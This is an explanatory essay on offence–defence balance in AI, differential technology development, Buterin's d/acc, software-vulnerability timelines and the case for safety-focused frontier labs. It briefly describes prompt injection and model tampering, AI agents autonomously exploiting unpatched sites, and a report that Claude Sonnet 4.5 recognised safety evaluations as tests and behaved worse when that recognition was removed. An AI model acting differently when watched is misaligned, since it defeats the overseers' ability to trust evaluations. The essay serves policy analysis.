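# Offensive and defensive AI development: dividing the work among developers and coordinating it

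## What it means for a technology to favour attack or defence

The offence–defence balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to stop the attack. Political scientists developed the idea to study war between states. Researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because an AI system that finds weaknesses in software is useful both to people who repair them and to people who break in. The companies that build such systems therefore have to decide what to work on and in what order. Some could make AI more capable while others find and block the attacks that new capabilities make possible. Whether that division makes sense depends first on what it means for a technology to help one side.

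### A ratio of costs

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) traces the idea to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who saw two ways in which attack can be easier than defence. A dollar spent on attack may achieve more than a dollar spent on defence, or a side may gain something by moving first. Most later writers kept only the comparison of spending. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. In a simple example that Sean Lynn-Jones gave in 1995, the balance is 3:1 if a state must invest $3 million to defeat a state that has invested $1 million.

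Defined this way, a higher ratio favours the defender. If the ratio is above one, comparable spending leaves the defender ahead and the situation is defence-dominant. If it is below one, the situation is offence-dominant. Garfinkel and Dafoe invert the ratio, so a larger number means an easier attack. Anyone comparing figures from different papers therefore has to check which definition each paper uses.

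Lynn-Jones's definition assumes that if an attacker needs $3 million to beat a defender's $1 million, it needs $6 million to beat $2 million, which may not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid this assumption by tying the ratio to what the defender has actually deployed, but they still treat success as all or nothing, and a cyberattack on a power grid can partly succeed. To avoid both problems, Garfinkel and Dafoe define F(A, D) as the degree of success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who invests D. The balance is then D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success, which is one third in Lynn-Jones's example. This ratio can change as D grows, so attack may become easier or harder when two rivals both double their budgets. Investment can be measured in money, military units, or the value of whatever each side gave up to pay for the fight.

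An offence–defence balance is also specific to an aim, a form of conflict and a set of actors, so the claim that "AI favours attackers" is incomplete unless it specifies the attack and the target. For this reason, Garfinkel and Dafoe think it is often better to speak of "an" offence–defence balance than of "the" balance. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) contrast large technology companies, which employ their own researchers to hunt for software flaws, with "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software and are slow to update it. An attacker using the same tools may gain little for the effort against the first and a great deal against the second. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) point out in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that a single AI system can also be offence-dominant in one area of use and defence-dominant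 in another.

### Defensive technology, defensive use, defence-dominant situation

People often treat these three as one thing, and a good deal of confusion about AI policy follows from it.

A defensive technology is one that people build for protection. The Maginot Line, a string of fortifications along part of France's eastern border, is a clear example because fortifications can't be used to invade a neighbour. But it did not make France's situation defence-dominant. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the fortifications did not extend along the Belgian border, probably in part because of the cost, and the German plan in the Second World War exploited the gap.

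A vulnerability scanner is a program that searches software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that someone can abuse. A bank that scans its own systems gets a list of flaws to repair, but a thief who scans the bank may get the same list and use it to break in. A technology like this is dual-use, meaning that it can serve both attack and defence, or more broadly both harm and benefit. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI in the same terms, noting that a capability that lets attackers discover vulnerabilities rapidly also lets defenders find and patch them first. It adds that developers who make their models refuse too many questions about cybersecurity hamper defenders as well as attackers.

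Corsi and colleagues define defensive AI applications as systems "designed or utilized" to protect, detect and respond to threats. That definition suits a survey of what AI does, but it groups tools that mainly help the defender, like a fortress, with tools that attackers can also use, like a vulnerability scanner. A developer deciding what to build needs to distinguish the two, because a better scanner helps both sides, and the result depends on who gets it and who acts on its findings first.

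A situation can favour defence without containing any protective technology. Machine guns do not shield anyone, but together with barbed wire they tilted land warfare far towards defence before the First World War, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) recall in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*. Most analysts at the time missed the shift, and the years of trench warfare surprised the governments that fought them. They could not tell which side a weapon would help by looking at it, even when it was already in service.

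### Capability work and attack finding

Capability work is research and engineering that makes AI systems able to do more, such as training a model to write better code. Attack finding means searching for attack vectors, the routes by which someone can attack or misuse a system, to close them.

In AI, the search for attacks has several targets. One is ordinary software, which AI tools search for flaws. Another is the AI system itself. Bengio and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which an attacker manipulates an AI system through malicious inputs such as instructions hidden in a web page, and tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development so that it later misbehaves under chosen conditions. A third target is misuse by the model's own customers, which need not involve a flaw in any program. In 2025, several companies tested new models before release, could not rule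 out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards.

The two kinds of work draw on much the same skills. Murphy and Stone observe that developers have ordinary commercial reasons to train models that understand and write code, and that those skills transfer directly to finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Attack finding differs from an attacker's own search in its purpose and in its last step, which is to close the route of attack. Someone who publishes a flaw before anybody can repair it has done part of the attacker's research.

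### The life of one software flaw

Cybersecurity has the most developed vocabulary for that last step. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) adapts a 2015 framework that names nine dates in a vulnerability's life, from the day it enters the software to the day an organisation installs the fix. A shorter version is enough here: someone finds the flaw and reports it, the maker patches it, and users install the patch, though attackers may exploit the flaw first.

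In 2026 an AI research agent called Hacktron found a flaw (publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-1731) in two BeyondTrust products for remote access and remote support. The flaw let an outsider run commands on the machine without logging in.

The usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells those who can fix a flaw before telling the public. Keeping the flaw secret gives them time to repair it, but AI may be making that secrecy harder to keep. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer who knew only roughly what a flaw was about and had his own AI agents look for it. They found the exploit, a working way to abuse the flaw, well before the public patch. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a rumour may be enough for AI to find an exploit.

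**Patched.** A patch fixes the flaw. Writing a patch and releasing it are separate steps, particularly in open-source software, where a fix can be in the public code before any finished release includes it. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) tracked vulnerabilities in Maven, a system for sharing Java libraries. In about 82% of cases, a fixed release was ready by the time the US National Vulnerability Database published the flaw, and this share was almost the same whether the maintainers had made the fix quietly or openly. In 106 cases the release came later, and projects that relied on the library waited weeks to months for a fixed version to install.

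A patch protects only the machines on which it is installed. It also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see which lines changed. Security researchers call a flaw an "n-day" if the maker has fixed it but some machines still lack the update. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, Google reported in November 2026 that an AI system was comparing versions around the clock, writing attacks from the results and launching them at unpatched websites with no human approving each step. Users are often slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

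Two weeks would have been too long for BeyondTrust's customers. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Google research showing that one group of attackers was using the vulnerability CVE-2026-1731 within four days of its public disclosure, and five more groups within seven. They stole data and installed malicious software, including programs that mine cryptocurrency at the victim's expense. This case is not typical, since Google's researchers saw attackers exploit only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026.

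Sometimes attackers exploit a vulnerability before it becomes publicly known. Such a vulnerability is called a zero-day. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy cite an older study of 18 zero-days, which attackers had used for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000. Disclosure warned defenders, but it also alerted attackers who had not known about the flaws.

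These intervals are hard to measure. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy gathered open records on 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. They found a disclosure date for 98% and evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but no record of when the maker learned of any of the flaws. Leaving out bulk listings, they could put patch and exploitation in order for 366 vulnerabilities. The patch evidence came first in 307 and second in 59, where it trailed by a median of 7.6 days. The order of the actual events may differ, because an "exploitation date" is usually the day a catalogue listed the flaw, sometimes years after the first attack. Claims that AI has lengthened or shortened some stage of a flaw's life depend on similarly incomplete and imprecise dates.

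### Who does the work

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside evaluators, such as Apollo Research, test other organisations' models. Their results can differ from the developer's. Bengio and colleagues mention reports of third parties who added supporting software around a model and got stronger hacking performance than tests before release had measured. Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute builds tools for evaluating models, and the US standards agency NIST has evaluated how attackers can hijack AI agents.

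Security firms find flaws and respond to break-ins. Some, such as Google's Wiz and Mandiant, belong to frontier developers. Much of the repair work falls to volunteers who maintain free software that large businesses depend on. Sundararajan's *Black October* describes how AI-assisted researchers at Wiz and Calif, a firm that used OpenAI's models, found two critical flaws in the web language PHP in October 2026, and how volunteers did much of the patching. By one estimate, around 70% of all websites run some version of PHP.

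Open-weight developers publish a model's parameters for anyone to download, and they cannot undo the release. Bengio and colleagues point out that an attacker with such a model can work offline, where no company can monitor them, and can remove its safeguards. Some frontier developers instead give vetted organisations products that the public does not get. This practice, called trusted access, is meant to create a defender's window, the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equivalent one.

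Calling AI developers "safety-focused" or "accelerationist", depending on whether they put safety or speed first, describes their stated priorities better than their daily work. Google builds frontier models and has also used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fix it before the affected version shipped. OpenAI leads a consortium for AI cyber-defence, according to Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?*. Sundararajan reports that Anthropic has checked more than 100 open-source libraries with formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish whether a program meets its requirements. Having a written safety policy does not distinguish the two groups either, since 12 companies published or updated one for their most capable models in 2025. The labels would be more informative if they were based on what a company gives up when safety and speed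 conflict, but that is much harder to observe.

### Two forms of the question

The strict version of the question is whether separate organisations should do the two kinds of work, with one group of developers advancing capabilities and another only finding ways to attack systems and closing them. Some security firms and outside evaluators already come close to the second role. In the loose version, every organisation does both kinds of work, and the question is how much of each to do and in what order. Examples include how many people a developer assigns to finding attacks and whether defenders receive a new tool before the public does. The loose version could be good policy even if the strict one proved impossible.

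Several positions compete over the answer:

- Supporters of differential technology development want to speed up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones, so that protection arrives first; d/acc, the programme of Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, favours defensive and decentralised technologies in particular.
- Supporters of safety-focused frontier developers hold that cautious companies should build the most capable models themselves, because others will build them anyway.
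- Accelerationists, including the movement that calls itself e/acc, hold that AI progress should go as fast as possible with few restraints.
- Advocates of a slowdown hold that developers should delay or halt capability work at the frontier until protection has caught up.

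## The case for building defences first and dividing the work

The idea of differential technology development grew out of doubts about bans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, in a passage that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints with comments. Bostrom thought it probably impossible to stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Regulators can tolerate some cheating on a ban on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. People can still affect how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to bring helpful ones into use faster,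 especially those that make other technologies less hazardous.

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom wanted more research into vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and wanted to delay biological weapons for as long as possible. He considered developments neutral if they help attack and defence equally, unless they come from "countries we identify as responsible", in which case they increase those countries' lead over possible enemies. He also wanted to promote superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, early, because humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help against other threats. Nielsen suspects that few people would now class work on superintelligence as differential technology development.

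Bostrom restated the principle in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Betz (2017), who mapped the book's arguments in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, summarises it as slowing the development of dangerous technologies, "especially ones that raise the level of existential risk", and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce existential risks from nature or other technologies. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. In 2002 Bostrom had written mainly of slowing implementation, which a government can do by regulating products, whereas slowing development requires intervening in research.

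The principle doesn't settle which technologies to speed up and which to slow down. Betz maps a dispute over cognitive enhancement (making people more intelligent) in which both sides can appeal to the principle. Smarter people might build superintelligence sooner, which is a reason to slow enhancement down, but they would also be better at working out how to control it.

### Four classes of technology

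Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned Bostrom's idea into a proposal for governments, research funders and companies. They modelled it on climate policy, where advances in low-emission energy reduced the harm from fossil fuels. Work on responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, but they looked at how technologies affect one another. In a summary for the Effective Altruism Forum, they define four classes of technology. The examples here follow a later chapter in *Differential Technology Development* by Sandberg, one of the paper's five authors.

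| Class | Effect on risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-increasing | Does slow, hidden harm or could cause a catastrophe | Research that makes dangerous pathogens spread more easily |
| Safety | Modifies the risky technology so that it does less harm | Coded locks on nuclear weapons |
| Defensive | Lowers the risk without modifying the risky technology | Vaccines against a whole class of pathogens |
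| Substitute | Gives similar benefits with less risk | Solar power in place of fossil fuels |

"Defensive" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use because it excludes protection that engineers build into the dangerous technology itself. The boundary is not always clear. For example, Sandberg classes seat belts and airbags as defensive technologies because they don't change the basic car, even though they come as part of it.

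### When the policy can work

For the policy to work, somebody must foresee, or at least recognise, what a technology will do, and somebody must be able to change when it arrives relative to others. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. In their forum summary, they add that the approach can still help after some harmful technologies have spread widely.

According to Sandberg, foresight is easier if the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology. Nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones that people could anticipate the power of nuclear weapons long before anyone built them. Foresight is also easier if a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, as cars did, because people have time to see what goes wrong. It is least reliable for indirect effects and for general-purpose technologies. AI is a general-purpose technology,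 so a judgement about one tool, such as a program that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, deserves more trust than a judgement about AI as a whole.

Sandberg reviews past attempts to hold technologies back. They tended to work if the equipment was large, expensive and visible, if few people wanted the result, or if one person or body could decide. Bans on human reproductive cloning held because demand was very low. US controls on strong encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code spread easily. None of the bans was completely effective. Frontier AI needs conspicuous data centres, which makes it easier to hold back, but demand is enormous and many companies and governments have a say, which makes it harder.

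Sandberg is more hopeful about speeding up protective technologies. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped, and growing sales have made that decline steady and rapid. The Manhattan and Apollo projects also sped up their technologies, probably by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Neglected fields that already have a working technical core are better candidates, and Sandberg remarks that being "unglamorous is often a good sign".

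His clearest example comes from cryptography. A fully developed quantum computer could break nearly all current encryption. People have known this well in advance, so researchers are racing to put quantum-safe encryption in place before such machines become powerful. The danger follows directly from what a quantum computer does, and the new encryption blocks it directly, whereas few threats from AI are so well specified.

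### A worked example of timing

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a dangerous capability arrives in year 4, the defence against it arrives in year 6, and each of the two unprotected years carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through both years is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%, which leaves a 9.75% risk of catastrophe. Over n unprotected years, the risk is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Case | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Risk |
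|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 | 9.75% |
| Defence one year sooner | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 | 5% |
| Danger one year later | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 | 5% |
| Both one year sooner | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 | 9.75% |
| Both in half the time | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 | 5% |

Bringing the defence forward by a year reduces the risk exactly as much as delaying the danger by a year, while bringing both forward by a year leaves the risk unchanged. An accelerationist can cite the last row, where everything happens twice as fast and the risk falls to 5% even though nobody favoured defence. Bostrom argued similarly in 2002 that superintelligence would shorten the interval between dangerous nanotechnology and adequate defences against it. Nielsen replies that this is "not obvious at all", since superintelligence might help attackers more.

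The accelerationist's result holds only if defence speeds up as much as attack and the yearly chance of catastrophe stays at 5%. If vaccines still need clinical trials and users are still slow to install patches, the danger might arrive in year 2 and the defence in year 5, and the risk would rise to 14.3%. If faster progress packs two years' worth of attacks into one year, the risk returns to 9.75%.

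In the example, the danger accumulates over time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) follows Bostrom in calling this a state risk. A step risk instead comes all at once with an event, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. If the danger is purely a step risk, a defence that arrives one year after the event is no better than one that arrives two years after it.

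Delaying a dangerous technology can also do harm, because risk from other dangers accumulates in the meantime and the technology might have reduced it. McAleese guesses that an extra year of research would lower the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point, while a year of asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards adds about 0.0001%. He calls his AI figures very uncertain. Even so, the gap is so wide that natural hazards alone could hardly justify hurrying, although engineered diseases might.

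### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin made the idea political in a November 2023 essay, published a month after the investor Marc Andreessen's manifesto for faster technological progress. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes the essay at length. Buterin calls his position d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He agrees with accelerationists that delaying technology by even a decade would be extremely harmful. Unlike them, he thinks the pursuit of profit alone will not lead technology in the right directions.

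In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) lists four areas of defence: physical, biological, cyber and information. Physical defence includes solar panels and batteries, which make a community harder to cut off. Biological defence includes air filtering, early detection of viruses in wastewater, and vaccines with openly published designs. For cyber defence, he favours formal verification and sandboxing, which confines a program to limit the damage it can do. Information defence includes Community Notes, the system that lets users attach corrections to posts on X. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fails to spread even though nobody orders a lockdown, because buildings already filter their air and 60% of people follow simple advice from pocket virus detectors.

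Buterin thinks that defence and decentralisation support each other. If attack is easy, people need a protector, who may then keep that role permanently. Open and democratic societies can look after themselves when defence is easy, and his favourite example is Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade. He also thinks that central authorities are often a source of danger, and he criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne. By this standard, a cautious AI company that built the best defences and decided who could have them would still be a central point of control, and trusted-access programmes have the same drawback.

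Some of Buterin's evidence for public distrust of central control is weak. He ran nine polls on Twitter about advanced AI, and in every one a majority preferred a ten-year delay for everyone to a ten-year head start for a single group. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in alternatives to state-run currency, so the result is unsurprising.

Buterin found the criticism from AI safety researchers most compelling. They argued that building all these defences might be feasible in half a century, but that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. His first essay had no specific plan for slowing AI development, but in January 2025 he offered two fallbacks.

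He would start with legal liability. He would hold users liable because they decide what an AI system does, and also developers and companies that offer AI as a service, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. More unusually, he suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. This would give hospitals, banks and laboratories a financial reason to secure their machines.

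If that proved too weak, Buterin would want a "soft pause", the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would contain a trusted chip that lets it run only if it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. The signatures would authorise all devices or none, so a government could not exempt its own army.

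In the timing example, a soft pause delays the danger, and it helps only to the extent that work on defences continues in the meantime. Some of that work would need the same chips that the pause restricts. Any one signatory could also halt the world's industrial AI by refusing to sign, which would give each signatory a great deal of the central power that the programme set out to avoid. Buterin calls both fallbacks temporary stopgaps, because a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do now within five years.

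By January 2024, according to Nielsen, funders were increasingly supporting work on differential technological development in general. In autumn 2024 the Ethereum conference Devcon included a "d/acc Discovery Day" with speakers from all four areas of defence and from neurotechnology. Part of d/acc's appeal is that it gives engineers something to build, whereas Buterin observed in 2023 that the AI safety movement's main message to developers seemed to be that they should stop.

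### Why specialists might do the defending

None of this shows that separate organisations should do the defensive work. The usual argument for specialisation starts with financial incentives. Nielsen notes that markets supply some kinds of safety very well. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year, the aircraft never really recovered commercially, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. The market worked because passengers bore the risk and could see it. Markets do much worse when the harm falls on third parties, arrives late, or is spread thinly over many people. Nielsen adds that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created.

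When a company repairs a widely used piece of free software, its competitors benefit as much as it does. It therefore has much less reason to protect everyone else's products than its own. Organisations with a different source of income could do that work if somebody pays them.

Buterin wants to pay for such work as a public good, and he admits that this is hard. Under quadratic funding, an earlier scheme that he helped develop, projects had to campaign for attention, and obscure software that many other programs rely on received nothing. Under his newer scheme, deep funding, jurors answer narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to a given result, and by how much. Competing AI models then estimate the answers for all the other projects, and the final allocation uses the mix of models that best fits the jurors' answers. He presents deep funding as his latest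 attempt and expects more to follow.

A second argument is that outsiders have no product to protect. A developer's own testers may delay their employer's launch if they find a serious flaw, while an outside team loses nothing by finding one. In the cases Bengio and colleagues mention, third parties got stronger hacking results, which would fit this argument, though extra time and better supporting software could also explain them. Outsiders can also have conflicts of interest if they rely on the developer for access or fees.

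Supporters also argue that defence takes different skills. This is convincing for vaccine trials, ventilation and the upkeep of old hospital computers, which have little in common with training an AI model. It is much less convincing for finding software flaws, where, as Murphy and Stone observed, builders and attackers use the same coding skills.

The four classes suggest where a division of labour would work. An outside group can develop a vaccine or a substitute without asking the maker of the dangerous technology, but a safety technology has to be adopted by the maker. Sandberg recalls that the US military took many years to fit coded locks to its nuclear weapons after they became mandatory, because officers resented them, and that it may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He also cites a rule from security engineering that protection should be built in from the start, because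 it often does little when added late. AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems motives that keep them safe, is a safety technology. Outsiders can study it and test the results, but the developer that trains the model has to apply it. A strict division between builders and defenders therefore suits biology and shared software better than it suits the AI models themselves.

### Objections and replies

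Critics doubt that anyone can tell in advance which technologies will protect people. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. According to Sandberg, military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used his book to help design a stealth bomber.

Nielsen finds that well-informed people disagree about what counts as defensive. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield, which looked purely protective, would make an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have less to fear from retaliation. Some people tell Nielsen that brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. He accepts that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials, but the principle is supposed to guide decisions about new technologies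 with long-run effects, which are the hardest to classify. He recommends regular re-evaluation by independent people with different backgrounds. Sandberg replies that people who disagree about whether a technology is good overall often agree on what would make it safer, so a funder can act without settling the larger question.

Sandbrink and colleagues have become more cautious about the status they claim for their proposal. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) called it a "responsible innovation principle". The December 2023 revision described it as "one lens" for generating options, which decision-makers should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), dropped the old name. But the recommended action became stronger over the same period, from delaying risky technologies to delaying or halting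 them.

Another objection is that nobody has the authority to decide the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom conceded in 2002 that the extent of our influence "depends on how we define 'we'", in a passage that Nielsen reprints. The best reply is that only slowing down dangerous technologies needs everyone's agreement. Sandberg explains this with the unilateralist's curse, the tendency for a harmful action to happen when any one of many independent actors can take it by mistake. If each of ten developers has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous release to be harmless, the chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. By the same calculation, if each of ten funders has a one-in-ten chance of seeing the value of a useful defence, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them pays for it.

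One funder may not be enough, however, and Nielsen complains that d/acc relies largely on appeals to values when the market needs to change. Sandberg himself expects the approach to fail if people see their situation as zero-sum, and companies racing to build the most capable AI may well see it that way. Nielsen also worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that anyone could easily make once they knew how. He considers d/acc very sensible if no such technologies exist, but if some do, the only protection he sees is never to discover them, and d/acc includes no plan for that.

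Finally, work intended as defensive can help attackers or speed up the dangerous technology. Nielsen thinks that some AI safety research has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. AI companies often say that they must build more capable systems to learn how to align them. Nielsen agrees that this is true of their own systems, but expects it also to lead to much more capable systems that nobody has aligned. In the timing example, such work brings both dates forward, so it reduces the risk only if it brings the defence forward by more than the danger. How much defensive work adds to the danger is an empirical question, and cybersecurity offers the best chance of measuring it. In 2002 Bostrom made an exception for balanced advances of this kind, which he treated as beneficial in the hands of responsible countries. Applied to companies, this exception supports letting the most cautious developers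 lead, but it requires some way of identifying them.

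## The case for safety-focused developers at the frontier

Anthropic is the best-known attempt to be a safety-focused developer at the frontier. Former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, and it has long presented itself as more safety-minded than the other leading companies, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). OpenAI had already given the reasoning for this approach in its 2018 charter, which held that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how advanced AI affects society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. If that is right, the people who look for dangers should work in the same organisation as the people who build the models.

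### Why finding the dangers might require the newest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives several reasons for doing safety research on the largest models. Many of the company's most serious concerns might arise only in systems close to human level, and researchers could make little progress on them with weaker systems. Some safety methods also work only on large models. One is Constitutional AI, in which a model helps train itself by checking its answers against written principles. Researchers also need to see how such methods hold up as models grow. Finally, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger.

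A footnote adds that ordinary customer access is not enough. Customers can send requests to a model and read its replies, but safety researchers also need to retrain it and examine its internal calculations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety evaluations as tests, so its good behaviour in them might not predict its behaviour in real use. He also describes a separate experiment in which researchers altered a test model's internal state so that it no longer treated an evaluation as one, and the model behaved worse. That experiment required access to the model's internals, which a chat interface does not provide.

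The example is good evidence that researchers need deep access to a model, but weaker evidence that they need to build it themselves, because a developer could give an outside team the same access under contract. Anyone can also examine the internals of open-weight models, though these have usually trailed the best closed ones.

*Core views* also argues for building models because safety research does little good until someone puts it into real systems. Anthropic wants an organisation with the experience to do that quickly. That experience would help with alignment and other safety technologies that only a model's developer can apply. A company that has a dangerous model before anyone else can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic has tried to do with Project Glasswing.

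Anthropic divides the work among its own teams and sorts its research into three kinds. Capability work makes models better at any task, and the company says it generally does not publish this work, to avoid speeding up the field. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests whether those methods work and looks for their limits. Anthropic compares the last two to the "blue team" that defends a system in a security exercise and the "red team" that attacks it.

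### The argument in premises

The full case rests on six premises:

1. Someone will build extremely powerful AI even if the most cautious developers stay out.
2. The most serious dangers and attack vectors appear first in the most capable models.
3. Researchers need full access to those models to find and fix the dangers, and in practice only the companies that build them have it.
4. A cautious developer at the frontier changes what others do, because rivals copy its practices and governments listen to it.
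5. It remains cautious when caution costs it money or its place at the front.
6. The good it does outweighs the harm it does by adding to the race.

The first five claims are empirical, although the first and fifth are partly forecasts. The sixth is partly a value judgement, because it involves imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained his move to the company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025). He accepts much of the case but thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive. He puts the chance that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits.

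In a comment on a LessWrong post about *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic Institute essay, a reader states the sixth premise as the condition that a company's advantage in alignment must outweigh the acceleration it causes across the industry. In a simple version, let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a less careful company leads and *q* the chance if the cautious one leads. Let *s* be the chance that the cautious company takes the lead if it joins the race, and *d* the extra risk it adds by joining, whoever wins. Joining then changes the risk from *p* to *p* − *s*(*p* − *q*) + *d*, so it lowers the risk only if *s*(*p* − *q*) is greater than *d*.

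Suppose *p* is 20%, *q* is 10% and *s* is 30%. The cautious company's chance of leading then reduces the risk by 3 percentage points. If the company also adds 2 points by speeding everyone up, the total risk falls to 19%; if it adds 4, the risk rises to 21%. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The calculation also leaves out any influence on rivals, which would lower *p*. But it shows why people who agree about how dangerous AI is can disagree about whether to join Anthropic.

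### Would someone else build it anyway?

Amodei thinks that stopping AI development, or even slowing it substantially, is unrealistic. The recipe for building powerful AI is simple, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, authoritarian governments would continue, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement with them. He would instead deny those governments advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give the democracies a lead of perhaps a few years, and they could use some of it to build more carefully. He wants laws and industry standards to restrain the race between companies within the democracies.

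In his review, *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's essay entirely consistent with his earlier statements and a mildly positive sign about Anthropic. By September 2026 Amodei was calling on the industry to pace frontier development, so he evidently sees some room for coordination.

Carlsmith gives the first premise even more weight. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence currently justify the danger of building it. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else might build it instead. In principle, the world could remove that justification by agreeing that nobody will build it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He writes that a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company now aiming at superintelligence, including Anthropic, to continue.

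Carlsmith does not conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. One argument for doing so is that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing but all would do better if none did, so Anthropic should act as it wants everyone to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will press ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not influence them. He does think a time may come when Anthropic should drop out and work on advocacy or on alignment research that it gives away.

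However, every competitor can argue that "someone worse would do it." If five companies each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, though all may be sincere. OpenAI's charter used similar reasoning before Anthropic existed, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to compete with it. To use the argument honestly, a company would need evidence of its own carefulness that its rivals could not match.

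### The critics who expect caution to make no difference

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long studied the alignment of superintelligent AI, think the careful company would fail too. Its president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025. Khan's *Nate Soares* summarises their view of the race to superintelligence as a "suicide race". On this view, *p* and *q* in the formula are both close to 100%, so the cautious company gains almost nothing by leading and does only harm if it speeds up the race. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that most of the biggest AI companies are on record as trying to build superintelligence, which would mean the cautious companies have the same goal as the others.

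Amodei accepts that an AI system could turn against people, but he doesn't think first principles show this to be inevitable or even probable. He thinks MIRI-style arguments rest on too many hidden assumptions, in particular that a model will pursue a single goal relentlessly. In practice, models have picked up a wide range of humanlike motives from their training text. MIRI's supporters can answer that today's models are too weak to be a test of those arguments.

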